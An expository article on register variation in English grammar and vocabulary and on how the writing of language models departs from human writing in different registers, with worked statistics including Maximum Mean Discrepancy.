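Research articles have far more phrases that expand a noun, while conversation has more clauses that depend on a verb. Biber and Gray found about twice as many dependent clauses in conversation, which contradicts the common belief that academic writing is complex because it puts clauses inside clauses. Their eight-word example, "You know you could get what you wanted", has two clauses embedded in its main clause. Academic sentences often have a single verb and many words modifying the nouns. A text with the average rate of every feature would combine fairly high rates of embedded clauses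 and expanded nouns, a mixture typical of neither register.

"To" clauses are an exception because their rates are so similar that an average of about 4 describes both registers quite well. With more than two registers, one may lie near the average. General fiction, for example, is close to the average on the first dimension of Biber's 1988 study but far from it on the narrative dimension. Biber's claim that the average describes no register is too strong for some single features but more convincing for a full description of a register's grammar.

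### Phrases and the company words keep

Biber found similar gaps in vocabulary. In one test, he looked for four-word sequences that recur in many different texts, such as "I don't want to" or "on the other hand". In conversation, 133 such sequences occurred more than 20 times per million words. Only four of them, or 3%, were also that frequent in academic writing.

This kind of cut-off slightly exaggerates the contrast, because a sequence that occurs 21 times in one register and 19 times in the other counts as unshared. But the most frequent sequences suggest that the difference is real. "I don't know what", "do you want to" and "are you going to" each occur more than 100 times per million words in conversation. In academic writing, only "on the other hand" and "in the case of" are that common.

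Speakers repeat whole strings of words, while academic writers more often reuse a frame and change the word in the middle. The frame "in the … of" occurred 6,325 times in the academic texts, and its most common filler, "case", accounted for only 8% of those occurrences.

A list of frequent word sequences from a mixed corpus would present some sequences from one register as general English and leave out others altogether. Suppose a sequence occurs 30 times per million words in conversation and never in academic writing. In a corpus with equal amounts of each, its rate falls to 15, below the threshold of 20, so it is left off the list.

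Even the same verb combines with different words in different registers. Common combinations in conversation include "have lunch", "have fun", "make phone calls" and "take naps", while those in informational writing include "have implications", "make assumptions" and "take precedence over". Biber's lists of words that commonly go with "have", "make" and "take" barely overlap between the two registers, although "make sense", "make decisions" and "take advantage of" appear in both. A dictionary based on a mixed corpus might include most of these combinations, but a learner could not tell from it that "have implications for" sounds odd in casual conversation.

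### Occurrences, texts and whole corpora

Researchers who keep registers apart can still go wrong if they lose track of what they are counting. Biber distinguishes three units of observation: the single occurrence of a form, the text, and the whole corpus.

A study of single occurrences records which variant of a construction the speaker or writer chose in each example. English speakers can say "I thought that you did it" or "I thought you did it". Biber took 1,000 such clauses from each of three registers. Writers of academic prose kept "that" in 94% of them, newspaper writers in 73% and people in conversation in 14%.

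The percentages show only how often people choose "that" after a verb when they use a clause that allows it. They don't show how often people use such clauses, because the sample contains 1,000 from each register, however much text it took to find them. So the percentages don't establish that "that" after a verb is over six times as common in academic prose as in conversation.

The rate at which a form occurs is the product of two quantities:

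rate of a form = occasions for the choice per 1,000 words × share of occasions on which people choose the form

Conversation has about 10.8 of these clauses per 1,000 words, and research articles have 2.6. Multiplying each rate by the share of clauses that keep "that" gives roughly 1.5 clauses with "that" in conversation and 2.4 in academic writing. These results are approximate because the figures come from different samples. They agree with Biber's direct count, in which conversation is only somewhat below academic prose. Newspapers have the highest rate of clauses with "that" of the three, because their writers use many such clauses and usually keep the word.

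Careful researchers confuse the two perspectives too, or at least word their findings in a way that invites confusion. Szmrecsanyi and Hinrichs wrote in 2008 that the form in "the bridge's closure" is "more frequent" in speech than in writing. Their data showed how often people chose this form over "the closure of the bridge", which was 59.6% of the time in a spoken corpus and 36.2% in a written one. In running text, however, the form with "'s" occurs about 800 times per million words in conversation, 2,300 times in academic writing and 9,000 times in newspapers. Speakers prefer it when either form is possible, but they face that choice much less often than writers do.

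To bring the two perspectives closer together, Biber, Szmrecsanyi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Expanding the scope of grammatical variation* that researchers should count a third option, as in "the bridge closure", and try to account for every instance, not only those where the options are interchangeable.

Averaging over registers distorts proportions as well as rates. People keep "that" in 14% of the clauses in conversation and 94% of those in academic writing. In an equal mix of the two, the pooled figure would be about 30% rather than the midpoint of 54%, because conversation supplies four-fifths of the clauses. Even a corpus with equal amounts of text from each register can therefore give one of them far more influence, and the imbalance changes from one construction to the next.

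A study that takes the text as its unit calculates a rate for each text, as Biber and Gray did when they counted adjectives. A researcher can then report how much conversations differ from one another as well as their average. The third option is to treat the whole corpus, or the whole of each register within it, as one observation. This gives a rate but no information about spread, so a few unusual texts may produce a high figure without anyone noticing. Biber acknowledges that the counts in the *Longman Grammar of Spoken and Written English*, a 1999 reference work that Biber co-wrote, are of this kind. They include the newspaper figure of 9,000 per million words, which doesn't show whether most news reports are close to that rate.

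Researchers observe texts but generalize about registers, the populations that the texts represent. Each text supplies one rate for each feature. The 429 research articles are therefore 429 observations supporting one generalization, which should include how widely the articles vary. Similarly, 500 news reports generated by a model are 500 observations of one register, and none of them is evidence about conversation. Splitting one report into 500 sentences would provide less evidence than 500 separate reports, because sentences from one text tend to resemble each other.

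### Does a bigger corpus solve the problem?

A larger corpus reduces sampling error, but it does not make an average over registers describe any of them. With a standard deviation of 9, the average from 100 research articles will typically be within about 1 of the true figure for research articles, and the average from 10,000 will be within about 0.1. But neither sample contains any information about conversation. Adding text to a mixed corpus in the same proportions only gives a more precise estimate of the mixture's average, which is still 20.3 away from both registers.

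Biber (1993) argues in *Using Register-Diversified Corpora for General Language Studies* that studies of a language in general need corpora that cover a wide range of registers. Such a corpus is hard to collect because nobody knows at the start how much the registers vary. Biber's *Representativeness in corpus design* (1993) recommends working in cycles, in which the compilers begin with a provisional design and a pilot corpus, measure the variation in it, collect more texts, and revise the design.

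A better version of the reply is that huge collections from the internet contain many registers, so in practice size brings variety. This is often true, and it may explain why a language model trained on such a collection can write both a recipe and a legal notice. A model can adjust to its context, so the averaging argument does not imply that it blends registers or produces 36.8 adjectives per 1,000 words everywhere. Only measurement can show how well it adjusts. The argument concerns people who describe the collection, or the model's output, with one figure. Variety helps them only if they know which texts belong to which register.

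### Preferences that hold across registers

Some linguists object that registers differ in how often forms occur but share the same underlying grammar. If so, general statements about how people choose between forms would hold across registers. Stefanowitsch and Gries (2008) tested this with the passive, using a statistic that combines frequency and preference to find which verbs the construction attracts. They concluded that the difference between speech and writing had essentially no effect on the construction's meaning.

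Biber disputes the method because some of its results are hard to believe. It picks out "readmitted", "adduced" and "extruded" as typical of the passive in speech, as opposed to writing, probably because the very few speakers who say "adduce" tend to use it in the passive. The passives that people do hear in conversation involve verbs such as "made", "done", "called" and "paid".

Simple counts also show large differences for individual verbs. Academic writers use "find" in the passive 46% of the time ("cracks were found"), and speakers less than 1% of the time. "Allow" shows the opposite pattern and is passive 57% of the time in conversation ("you're not allowed") and 7.5% in academic writing. These figures are strong evidence that register substantially affects which verbs appear in the passive, but they don't directly refute Stefanowitsch and Gries's narrower claim that the passive means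 the same thing in both registers.

Register can also change which factors influence a choice. Newspaper writers drop "that" more than 70% of the time when the two clauses have the same subject, as in "she said she would go", but only about 15% of the time when the subjects differ. In conversation, people drop it over 80% of the time in both cases. But speakers nearly always keep "that" when another noun or pronoun comes between the verb and the clause, as in "They told him that it's dangerous". This factor has little influence in newspapers.

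Some preferences do appear to be stable across registers. Questions and "if" clauses make British speakers and writers more likely to choose "be going to" over "will" in both conversation and newspapers. Negation has this effect in newspaper articles but not in conversation, so each construction has to be checked before generalizing about it. Even a perfectly stable preference would not justify an average rate, because registers would still differ in how often the choice arises.

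### When the mixture is what matters

Sometimes a researcher wants to know about a mixture of registers. Suppose a psychologist wants to estimate how frequent adjectives are in the language someone hears and reads in a year, and nine-tenths of that language is like conversation while the rest is like research articles. The estimate should be 20.6 adjectives per 1,000 words, which describes neither register but is the right answer to the psychologist's question.

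The weights are difficult to set because they differ from person to person. A scientist who reads all day will have a very different mixture of registers from a shopkeeper. The right proportions for a whole language are disputed, and Váradi, in *Corpus Linguistics*, is one of the critics of Biber's account of what makes a corpus representative.

Even when the weights are known, the average is not a good standard for a writer. Someone who used 20.6 adjectives per 1,000 words in every text would match the psychologist's figure, but their research articles would have barely a third of the usual number. If a study needs one score, it should measure the gap in each register first and then combine the gaps. In the equal mix, the writer who used 36.8 everywhere would then have an average error of 20.3 instead of zero. How to weight the registers for a language model is a separate question. Publishing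 the separate figures also lets readers calculate any weighted average, whereas they cannot recover the separate figures from an average.

Biber's own figures are open to a similar criticism, because each register is itself a mixture. The 57.1 for research articles pools history with medicine, and articles from 1965 with articles from 2005, so a historian might reasonably say that it does not describe history articles. Registers at every level are mixtures, and the harm done by pooling depends on how large the gaps between the smaller groups are compared with the variation inside them. The gap in adjectives between conversation and research articles is more than four times the standard deviation within each, so pooling them produces a figure that fits almost no text. If history and medical articles differed by only 2 or 3 adjectives per 1,000 words, pooling them would do little harm for most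 purposes.

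## Which habits of machine writing hold in every register?

Averaging over registers does little harm if models depart from the human norm in the same direction in every register. If models overused nominalizations in conversation, news and research articles alike, the general claim that they overuse them would be true even if the size of the excess varied. Researchers have found several habits that come close to this, which is strong evidence that some general claims can be made about machine-generated language.

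*Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025) surveys 44 studies that compare machine text with human text. The studies most often reported that machine text has a formal, impersonal style, with more nouns, prepositions and determiners (words like "the" and "this") and a less varied vocabulary. Their findings on word length, sentence length and emotional content conflicted.

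The survey's evidence is narrow. Of its 44 studies, 25 used GPT-3.5, 40 covered English, and only one, Sardinha (2024), compared genres at any length. The most common material was scientific texts, news and essays, registers in which human writers also use many nouns. Terčon and Dobrovoljc themselves doubt that the findings apply to language models in general.

### Continuing a human text

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) compares human and machine texts that should belong to the same register. The researchers took 12,000 human texts from six categories (academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and film and television scripts) and cut two consecutive stretches of about 500 words from each. They gave each model the first stretch to continue for another 500 words, then compared the continuation with the human author's second stretch on 66 of Biber's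 features. Some models refused or wrote too little, which left 8,290 texts with usable output from every model.

The six models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of a small and a large Llama 3 model from Meta. The tuned models differed most from people in their use of features of dense prose. GPT-4o used present participial clauses, which are built on an "-ing" verb, at 5.3 times the human rate. One of its sentences about a fight has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It used nominalizations at 2.1 times the human rate and phrases joined by "and" at 1.9 times. But it used passives without a named agent only about half as often as people. Academic prose has many such passives, so GPT-4o wasn't simply using academic prose in other registers.

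Larger models wrote no more like people than smaller ones did. The researchers trained a classifier to use a text's feature rates to identify its source from among six models and the human author. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing, and most of its errors confused two sizes of the same model.

Vocabulary showed a similar pattern. GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did and included it in 23% of its outputs. Such words are unremarkable in fiction, but the outputs covered six categories of text, so a word that appears in nearly a quarter of all outputs is unlikely to be confined to stories.

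The researchers also tested their classifiers on abstracts of research papers. Classifiers that had learned to distinguish human writing from a single model's, usually with 93% to 98% accuracy, did much worse on the abstracts. Those trained on tuned models still beat chance, but those trained on the Llama base models fell to chance, at 50%. The tuned models must share some features with GPT-3.5, which wrote the machine abstracts. But because both the register and the model were new to the classifiers, the test can't show how much of the lost accuracy is due to register.

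The ratios for GPT-4o pool all six categories, so, like any average, they can hide differences between categories. Suppose people used a feature equally often in six categories of equal size, and a model matched them in five. To reach a pooled ratio of 5.3, the model would need about 27 times the human rate in the sixth category, which is hard to believe. To reach the nominalization ratio of 2.1, it would need only 7.6 times the human rate. Each register has to be measured separately to rule out the possibility that one register accounts for the whole difference.

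### Five registers, one at a time

Nieth and colleagues studied seven instruction-tuned models from four families (Apertus, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3) in five registers: conversation, introductions to academic papers, how-to articles, stories and news. In the main experiment, the models had no sample of human text to copy, unlike in the experiment by Reinhart and colleagues. A habit could hold or fail in each of the 35 combinations of model and register.

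| Habit, compared with people | Combinations where it holds | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Longer words | 35 of 35 | None |
| More present participial clauses | 33 of 35 | Both Qwen models, in stories |
| More nominalizations | 33 of 35 | Both Qwen models, in stories |
| More adjectives before a noun | 33 of 35 | Both Qwen models, in stories |
| Fewer past-tense verbs | 33 of 35 | Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, in stories |

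This is the best evidence for general habits of machine writing. Participial clauses and nominalizations, two of the features that stood out in GPT-4o, are overused here too, in every register and with a different kind of prompt. For example, a forum member and Gemma 3 12B each wrote a story from the idea of a Jeep that ends up in a rooftop office. The forum member's opening had two adjectives before nouns and no nominalizations, while Gemma's had ten such adjectives and two nominalizations.

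The table records only the direction of each difference, and the size may vary widely between registers. The 35 combinations are also not independent, since models of the same family write alike. Other features, such as ordinary nouns, are too frequent in some registers and too rare in others.

Machine texts may also resemble one another more than human texts do. Nieth and colleagues added up the variance of all 67 features and found that the models generally varied less than people in four of the five registers, but varied more in conversation. The claim that machine text is more uniform is therefore a weaker generalization than the claim that it has longer words.

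### Does genre or source matter more?

*Interpretable Stylistic Variation in Human and LLM Writing* (Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found that the style of models' texts varies with the task, which is not what we might expect if models shared a style that persisted across registers. The study analysed 467,985 texts by people and 11 models from RAID, a public collection built for testing detectors of machine text. The texts cover eight genres: abstracts, books, news, poetry, recipes, Reddit posts, reviews and Wikipedia articles. The prompts gave the genre and a title. The models date from 2019 (GPT-2 XL) to 2023 (GPT-4 and Llama 2), so the results describe systems several generations old.

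Rallapalli and colleagues averaged the 67 Biber features for each combination of eight genres and 12 sources, human or model, which gave 96 points. They plotted these points in two dimensions using principal component analysis, a method that compresses many correlated measurements into a few. Points from the same genre tended to lie together whatever their source. On average, for example, a GPT-4 recipe is closer to a human recipe than to a GPT-4 poem.

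The five features that the models overused most still included some familiar ones, such as nominalizations and relative clauses like "the dog that bit me". Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o overused these relative clauses too. Contractions were also among the five, although they don't belong to a dense, formal style. Within a single genre, human text tended to fall near the centre of the models' points. The models must therefore differ from people partly in different directions, and an average over models can look more human than any single model.

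Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about register. They compared 50 essays by college students with 50 Wikipedia entries, and asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, for essays and entries on the same topics. They first placed every text on a scale based on its rates of 27 common function words, such as "the", "not" and "that".

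Human essays scored higher on this scale than human Wikipedia entries in 97.5% of the 2,500 possible pairings of 50 essays with 50 entries. When the researchers told ChatGPT to pretend to be a college student and write 1,000 words, and separately asked it for a 1,000-word encyclopedia page, its essay scored higher in only 52% of pairs, which is close to chance. Plainer requests for "a college argumentative essay" or "a Wikipedia article" raised the figure to 93%. ChatGPT's essays still scored close to the human Wikipedia entries, though, and its two registers were closer together than the human ones.

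A second analysis, based on grammatical features, found that ChatGPT's essays and Wikipedia entries were both about as dense as human Wikipedia entries, while human essays were less dense. In both registers, ChatGPT used more nouns, nominalizations and phrases joined by "and" than people did.

Rallapalli and colleagues found that models adapt to genre, and Dentella and colleagues found that ChatGPT doesn't vary as people do. These findings can both be true because the two studies address different questions. Biber counted 16.5 adjectives before a noun per 1,000 words in conversation and 57.1 in research articles. Suppose a model uses 28 in conversation and 62 in articles. Its conversations are closer to human conversations (a difference of 11.5) than to human articles (29.1), and its articles are closer to human articles (4.9) than to human conversations (45.5). A method that groups averages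 by similarity will therefore put each set of machine texts with the human texts of the same register, and genre will seem to matter more than source.

In a comparison of matched texts, the model uses too many adjectives in both registers. It adapts to register, but less than human writers do, with its two registers 34 apart and the human ones 40.6 apart.

A model can overuse a feature in every register without varying less between registers. If it used 1.5 times the human number of adjectives everywhere, it would have about 25 in conversation and 86 in articles, a wider gap than people have. Reduced variation therefore needs separate evidence, which Dentella and colleagues provide for only one old model and two registers.

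The choice of genres also matters, because poems, recipes and abstracts differ so much that even a crude imitation of each will be grouped correctly. An argumentative essay and an encyclopedia entry are both expository prose on a set topic, and they differ mainly in whether the writer takes a position and addresses the reader. GPT-3.5 had trouble with this smaller difference. A plot of averages is a poor way to test for it because it hides how much the individual texts overlap.

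### Models of late 2025 and 2026

Newer models still write dense prose in the registers researchers have tested, though these are fewer than Nieth and colleagues covered. Colando, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each continue 1,227 research articles. Taken together, the machine texts had longer words and more participles, nominalizations and adjectives than either students' statistics reports from before ChatGPT or statisticians' published articles.

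These comparisons are not well matched, because the models were continuing articles from many sciences while the students were reporting on bicycle hire or New York housing. This may be why the students used more relative clauses such as "the graphs that are presented above" than the models did, which is the reverse of the earlier findings.

The student reports are a better test because the assignment, and therefore the register, stayed the same from 2021 to 2025. After ChatGPT became widely available, participles in the reports rose by 0.93 standard deviations, word length by 0.89, adjectives before nouns by 0.50 and nominalizations by 0.41. The most likely explanation is that students were using models or picking up their style.

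When models revise a text, they change it in the same direction. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that three models, including GPT-5 Mini, cut the pronouns in people's essays by roughly 40% to 60% and raised the number of adjectives by 57% to 90%. GPT-5 Mini also raised the number of nouns by 27%. But determiners fell by 25% to 50%, whereas the survey by Terčon and Dobrovoljc lists extra determiners and fewer adjectives as typical of machine text. The emphasis on nouns is more consistent across models than the other features in the survey's list.

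*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) is the widest test of recent models. It covers nine leading or near-leading models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, in casual chat, coding sessions and school essays. The researchers counted features that slow readers down, rather than those on Biber's list. All nine models used rare word combinations more often than people did, and they more often paired lifeless subjects with verbs that normally need living ones, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail." In chat, most of them also stacked more nouns (such as "summer park district classes") and more often left out "that" in phrases like "the job you hate".

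This combination is odd for a human register, because people stack nouns mainly in edited writing and leave out "that" mainly in speech. Biber's dimension scores might miss it, because the two excesses could cancel each other out within a score.

The human baselines are imperfect. Clark and colleagues compared chat with film subtitles, and essays with the work of American pupils in grades 6 to 12, although they had not asked the models to write as pupils. For rare word combinations, they had a human baseline only for the essays. As a second check, they paraphrased each sentence by machine-translating it into Japanese and back. The paraphrases had fewer rare combinations in all three settings, which suggests that plainer wording was available, although translation programs also tend to flatten language. The differences were generally smaller in essays than in chat and coding, so even these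 shared habits vary in strength with the situation.

Other habits belong to particular companies. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), three recent models identified the company behind a text with almost perfect accuracy and explained each answer. According to these explanations, GPT texts are full of hedges and aphorisms, Claude texts have dry wit and quiet endings, and Gemini texts pile up adjectives and intensifiers. These profiles are less reliable than counts, because a model's explanation may not be the real basis for its answer. But model families also differ in the counts. GPT-4o, for example, overused words like "barely" and "nearly", while every version of Llama 3 underused them.

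### Is instruction tuning the cause?

Most of these researchers suspect that instruction tuning causes these habits. Llama 3 provides the cleanest comparison, because its base and tuned versions share their original training. Reinhart and colleagues found that the base versions used most features at close to human rates, while the tuned versions overused participial clauses and nominalizations, as GPT-4o did. The inputs differed slightly, since the tuned models received an instruction along with the human text and the base models received only the text. This alone is unlikely to have produced such large differences, especially as the instruction asked the models to match the text's style.

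Rallapalli and colleagues found the same contrast without giving the models any human text. Chat versions overused dense features more than base versions did, and when the researchers grouped sources within each genre, human texts often grouped with the base models. But Cohere's base and chat models grouped closely together, and the size of the gap may also depend on the type of text.

Dentella and colleagues offer a more philosophical explanation, suggesting that ChatGPT's style is uniform because it has no communicative needs of its own and cannot read those of people. The Llama results count against this as a full account, because a base model has no more communicative needs than a tuned one, yet its grammar is closer to people's.

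Nobody has established which part of tuning is responsible. Reinhart and colleagues mention raters' preferences and the choice of practice tasks, such as summarizing, as possible causes, but companies do not publish enough detail to check. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) offers a clue from news. The researchers gave models a *New York Times* headline and the first three words of the article, and asked for the opening paragraph. Newer tuned models, such as GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, used a narrower range of grammatical constructions and word types than older base models did. They also used more participial phrases and coordinated nouns, and fewer names, dates and measurements.

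Gude and colleagues suspect that the newer models are more careful to avoid false statements. A model that doesn't know who crashed the plane can leave out the name and fill the sentence with description. This would explain part of the style in news, where a reporter would have the facts, but it fits stories less well, since a writer can invent any name. The tuned models are also newer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

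Clark and colleagues propose a different cause for the habits of recent models. Developers now train models extensively on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer and the text does not have to be pleasant to read. If that training also discourages long answers, it may reward compressed language. In the Olmo 3 family, whose versions are all public, the difficult features were more common in the tuned model than in the base model, and more common still in the version trained to reason at length.

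To test the idea, they trained a small model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences, with a penalty for length. Where English allows a longer and a shorter form, such as keeping or dropping "that", the model shifted towards the shorter one. When nothing kept it close to its original behaviour, it chose the short form over 98% of the time in the two "that" constructions it had practised. The preference spread to similar constructions it hadn't practised, but to only one of four unrelated ones. So a length penalty can change a model's grammar, although the experiment doesn't show that one did so in Claude or GPT-5.6.

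The earlier explanation is still needed, because the older habits appear without that kind of training. Nieth and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 and 3.3 were tuned on example answers and on preferences between answers. Both models overuse nominalizations and participial clauses. Some of the older habits also make sentences longer, since a phrase like "killing all on board" extends a sentence that was already complete. Clark and colleagues note that training on human preferences tends to reward longer answers. Recent models may therefore combine an older habit of padding with a newer habit of compression.

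If training produces these habits, it can also reduce them. Clark and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5.5 with its predecessor, Opus 5, on 21 combinations of feature and setting. Opus 5.5 used the difficult features less in 19 of them, and in eight cases the difference was clearly larger than the margin of error.

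## Does the most human-like model change from one register to another?

Two models can differ from human writing in the same way but to different degrees. Nieth and colleagues tested whether the same model comes closest to human writing in every register. If it does, one ranking of models is enough; otherwise, a ranking based on news reports may be wrong for how-to articles.

The study found that the most human-like model changes from one register to another, although the same few models were near the top in every register. The strength of this evidence depends on how the study matched the texts and measured the differences.

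### The same assignments for models and people

Besides the British conversations, forum stories and BBC news, the human texts were how-to articles from wikiHow and introductions to papers from a leading computational linguistics conference, published between 2009 and 2018. Each text comes with some information about its circumstances. The researchers gave this information to a model and asked it to write a text for the same occasion.

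| Register | Task in the prompt | Information about the human text |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Write a conversation between two or more people | Speakers' age range, gender, dialect, occupation and education; place, relationship, topics and activities |
| Paper introduction | Write as an author of papers for the conference | Title and abstract |
| How-to article | Write as a wikiHow author | Title and headline |
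| Story | Write as a member of the forum | Another member's suggestion for a story |
| News report | Write for a British newspaper | A one-sentence summary |

The model had a whole abstract to work from when it wrote a paper, but only one sentence when it wrote a news report, though the prompt let it add names and other facts. A BBC reporter would have had notes and quotations, so some of the difference between machine-written and human-written news may come from missing information rather than a poor grasp of journalism.

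Each model wrote 600 texts per register, for a total of 21,000. The researchers cut both human and machine texts to about 400 words because feature rates are unstable in shorter texts.

Anyone can download the seven models. They are Apertus 70B from a Swiss research project, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, Qwen 3 32B and 8B from Alibaba, and Gemma 3 27B and 12B from Google. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

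### Maximum Mean Discrepancy

A program calculated each text's standardized rates for the 67 features on Biber's list. For each register, the researchers could then compare 600 human texts with 600 from a model. Comparing only the averages would show whether the model uses too many nouns, but not whether its texts are too alike or combine features in ways that human texts do not.

Nieth and colleagues therefore used Maximum Mean Discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) present in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* as a way to decide whether two samples come from the same distribution. Gretton and colleagues use it, for example, to help biologists decide whether they can analyse measurements from two laboratories together.

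The calculation begins with the similarity of two texts, x and y:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / γ²)

Here ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two lists of numbers, calculated by squaring the difference on each feature, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Identical texts have a similarity of 1, and similarity falls towards 0 as the distance grows.

The bandwidth γ determines how quickly it falls. Researchers often set γ to the median distance between pairs of texts, although no theory explains when that is a good choice, according to *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014). Nieth and colleagues took the median from the human texts of each register.

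The squared discrepancy combines three averages:

MMD² = average similarity among human texts + average similarity among machine texts − 2 × average similarity between human and machine texts

If both sets come from the same distribution, a human text is on average as similar to a machine text as to another human text, and the terms cancel.

Suppose we have only two features, nouns and first-person pronouns, and two human texts. One human text is a standard deviation above average in nouns and a standard deviation below in pronouns, and the other is the reverse. Four invented models each write two texts:

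| Model | First text (nouns, pronouns) | Second text (nouns, pronouns) | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.126 |
| C | +1, +1 | −1, −1 | 0.155 |
| D | +3, −1 | +1, +1 | 0.417 |

The two human texts differ by 2 on each feature, so the squared distance between them is 4 + 4 = 8. They are the only pair, so 8 is also the median, which makes γ² = 8 and their similarity exp(−1) = 0.368. Each text also has a similarity of 1 with itself, so the average is (1 + 1 + 0.368 + 0.368) / 4 = 0.684. Model B's two texts are identical, so their average similarity is 1. Each has a squared distance of 2 from each human text, which gives a similarity of exp(−2/8) = 0.779. Model B's MMD² is therefore 0.684 + 1 − 2 × 0.779 = 0.126.

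Models A, B and C all match the human averages for nouns and pronouns, but only A matches the human texts. B writes the same text every time. C varies each feature as much as people do but combines them wrongly, since its text with many nouns also has many pronouns. D combines the features correctly but uses far too many nouns. Comparing averages would reveal only D's problem.

Gretton and colleagues prove that, with a similarity function like this one, MMD is zero for two whole populations only if their distributions are identical. Some other functions are less sensitive. A degree-two polynomial, for example, cannot distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance but different shapes.

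### How far apart are two sets of human texts?

Two samples of human texts will differ a little by chance, so a model should not have to reach an MMD² of zero. Nieth and colleagues measured the MMD² between two human samples from the same register and used it as the baseline. This baseline fell sharply as they raised the sample size from 50 texts to 400, and slowly after that, so they chose 600. At that size, the upper end of the 95% interval was about 0.0025 in every register.

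Other researchers have used the same idea. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) divides each difference between a model and people by the typical difference between two consecutive stretches of human text. *Frontier models need only one text* splits each writer's texts at random into two halves and compares the frequencies of common words and punctuation. Even halves by the same writer were about 0.2 apart.

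The baseline in Nieth and colleagues' study is strict because it measures only how much one set of BBC articles differs from another. Tabloid articles would probably fall outside that range too, even though people wrote them.

The choice of human texts can reverse a finding. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian, cites two earlier papers that disagree on whether machine text has a more varied vocabulary than human text, and attributes the disagreement to their different human comparison groups.

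The baseline also shrinks as samples grow, so with enough texts even a trivial difference would fall outside it. A model outside the human range differs detectably from people, but only the distance shows whether the difference is large.

### The rankings

All seven models fell outside the human range in all five registers, and each model's distance from the human texts was much larger than the chance variation between human samples. The table below lists the model closest to the human texts in each register. It also gives the accuracy of a program trained to tell human from machine texts in that register using the rates of 67 features. Guessing would be right half the time.

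| Register | Closest to the human texts | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Qwen 3 | 98.8% |
| Paper introductions | Apertus 70B | 95.1% |
| How-to articles | Apertus 70B | 92.0% |
| Stories | Qwen 3 | 92.3% |
| News reports | Qwen 3 | 95.4% |

Someone who tested the models only on news would choose Qwen, which would be the wrong model for academic introductions. A reversal like this would make register matter when choosing a model.

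However, Apertus and the two Qwen models were consistently among the closest to the human texts, and the main change between registers is which of them comes first. A single ranking across all five registers would have hidden this change, which matters to someone who needs a model for one register, but it would probably still have put these three ahead of the Llama and Gemma models.

Larger models were not consistently better or worse. Qwen models came closest to human writing in three registers, although two of the other models have 70 billion parameters. One of those two, Apertus, came closest in the remaining registers. The models come from different developers and differ in much besides size, so they are a poor test of size alone. But the result fits what Reinhart and colleagues found when they compared smaller and larger versions of the same models.

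A model's family predicted how it wrote better than its size did, since related models wrote alike even when one had several times as many parameters as the other. The Gemma models wrote very differently from all the others.

Nieth and colleagues can only guess why Apertus and Qwen came relatively close to people. Qwen's training data included text written by other models, while Apertus's consisted entirely of public human data, so training on machine-written text does not by itself seem to make a model's grammar less human. Apertus's instruction tuning used about 4 million examples, against more than 10 million for Llama 3.3, and Apertus was closer to people than Llama 3.3 in every register except conversation. That fits the suspicion that tuning causes much of the difference, but the two models also differ in their original training, so comparing them cannot separate the causes.

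### Why conversation is hardest

The distances were largest in conversation, where they were many times the human baseline, and much smaller in how-to articles. Distances from different registers are not strictly comparable, because each register has its own bandwidth, but a rough comparison is reasonable because the human baseline was about the same in all five registers. The classifier also identified machine conversations most easily, which is consistent with this comparison.

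All the models' conversations were less involved than the human ones on Biber's first dimension. Part of the difference may come from comparing invented talk with recorded talk, since novelists also write dialogue that is less involved than real conversation. Whether written dialogue should count as conversation at all is a separate question.

Other evidence suggests that the 67 features do not cover the whole problem. Norwegian SciTech News' *Why ChatGPT is bad at imitating people* (2025) reports research in which models copied their conversation partners too much, misused filler words, and opened and closed conversations unnaturally. Of these faults, Biber's list could capture only the filler words, by counting items such as "well" and "anyway". Nieth and colleagues also told the models that they could start in the middle of a conversation and need not finish it, so their study would have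 missed poor openings and closings.

### Differences that disappear in a pool

Some differences between machine and human writing reverse from one register to another. The models used ordinary nouns more often than people did in conversation, stories and how-to articles, but less often in academic introductions. Averaging across registers would therefore make the models look closer to people than they are. The lower rate in academic introductions may be partly because nominalizations, which the models overused, were not counted as ordinary nouns.

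Other differences belonged mainly to one register:

- In conversation, all the models used too many phrases like "the room in which we met", which sound bookish in speech.
- In stories, most overused clauses like "Built in 1960, the bridge was failing".
- In academic introductions, they overused split infinitives ("to fully explain") and pairs of words or phrases joined by "and".
- In news, they generally had too many relative clauses like "a storm that hit the coast".

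The differences between human and model dimension scores also varied by register. Every model except Apertus wrote academic introductions that were more narrative than the human ones. In stories, some models were less narrative than people, while others were equally or more narrative. Human how-to articles and stories tended to score higher than machine ones on overt persuasion. In the how-to articles, this is probably because people used more words like "if" and "must" to give instructions, not because they argued harder.

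The models generally varied less than people in four registers but more in conversation. Nieth and colleagues compared each model's total variance with the human total, which is about 67 because each standardized feature has a variance of 1 in the human texts. Apertus 70B and Llama 3.1 8B were exceptions in academic introductions, where they fell within the human range.

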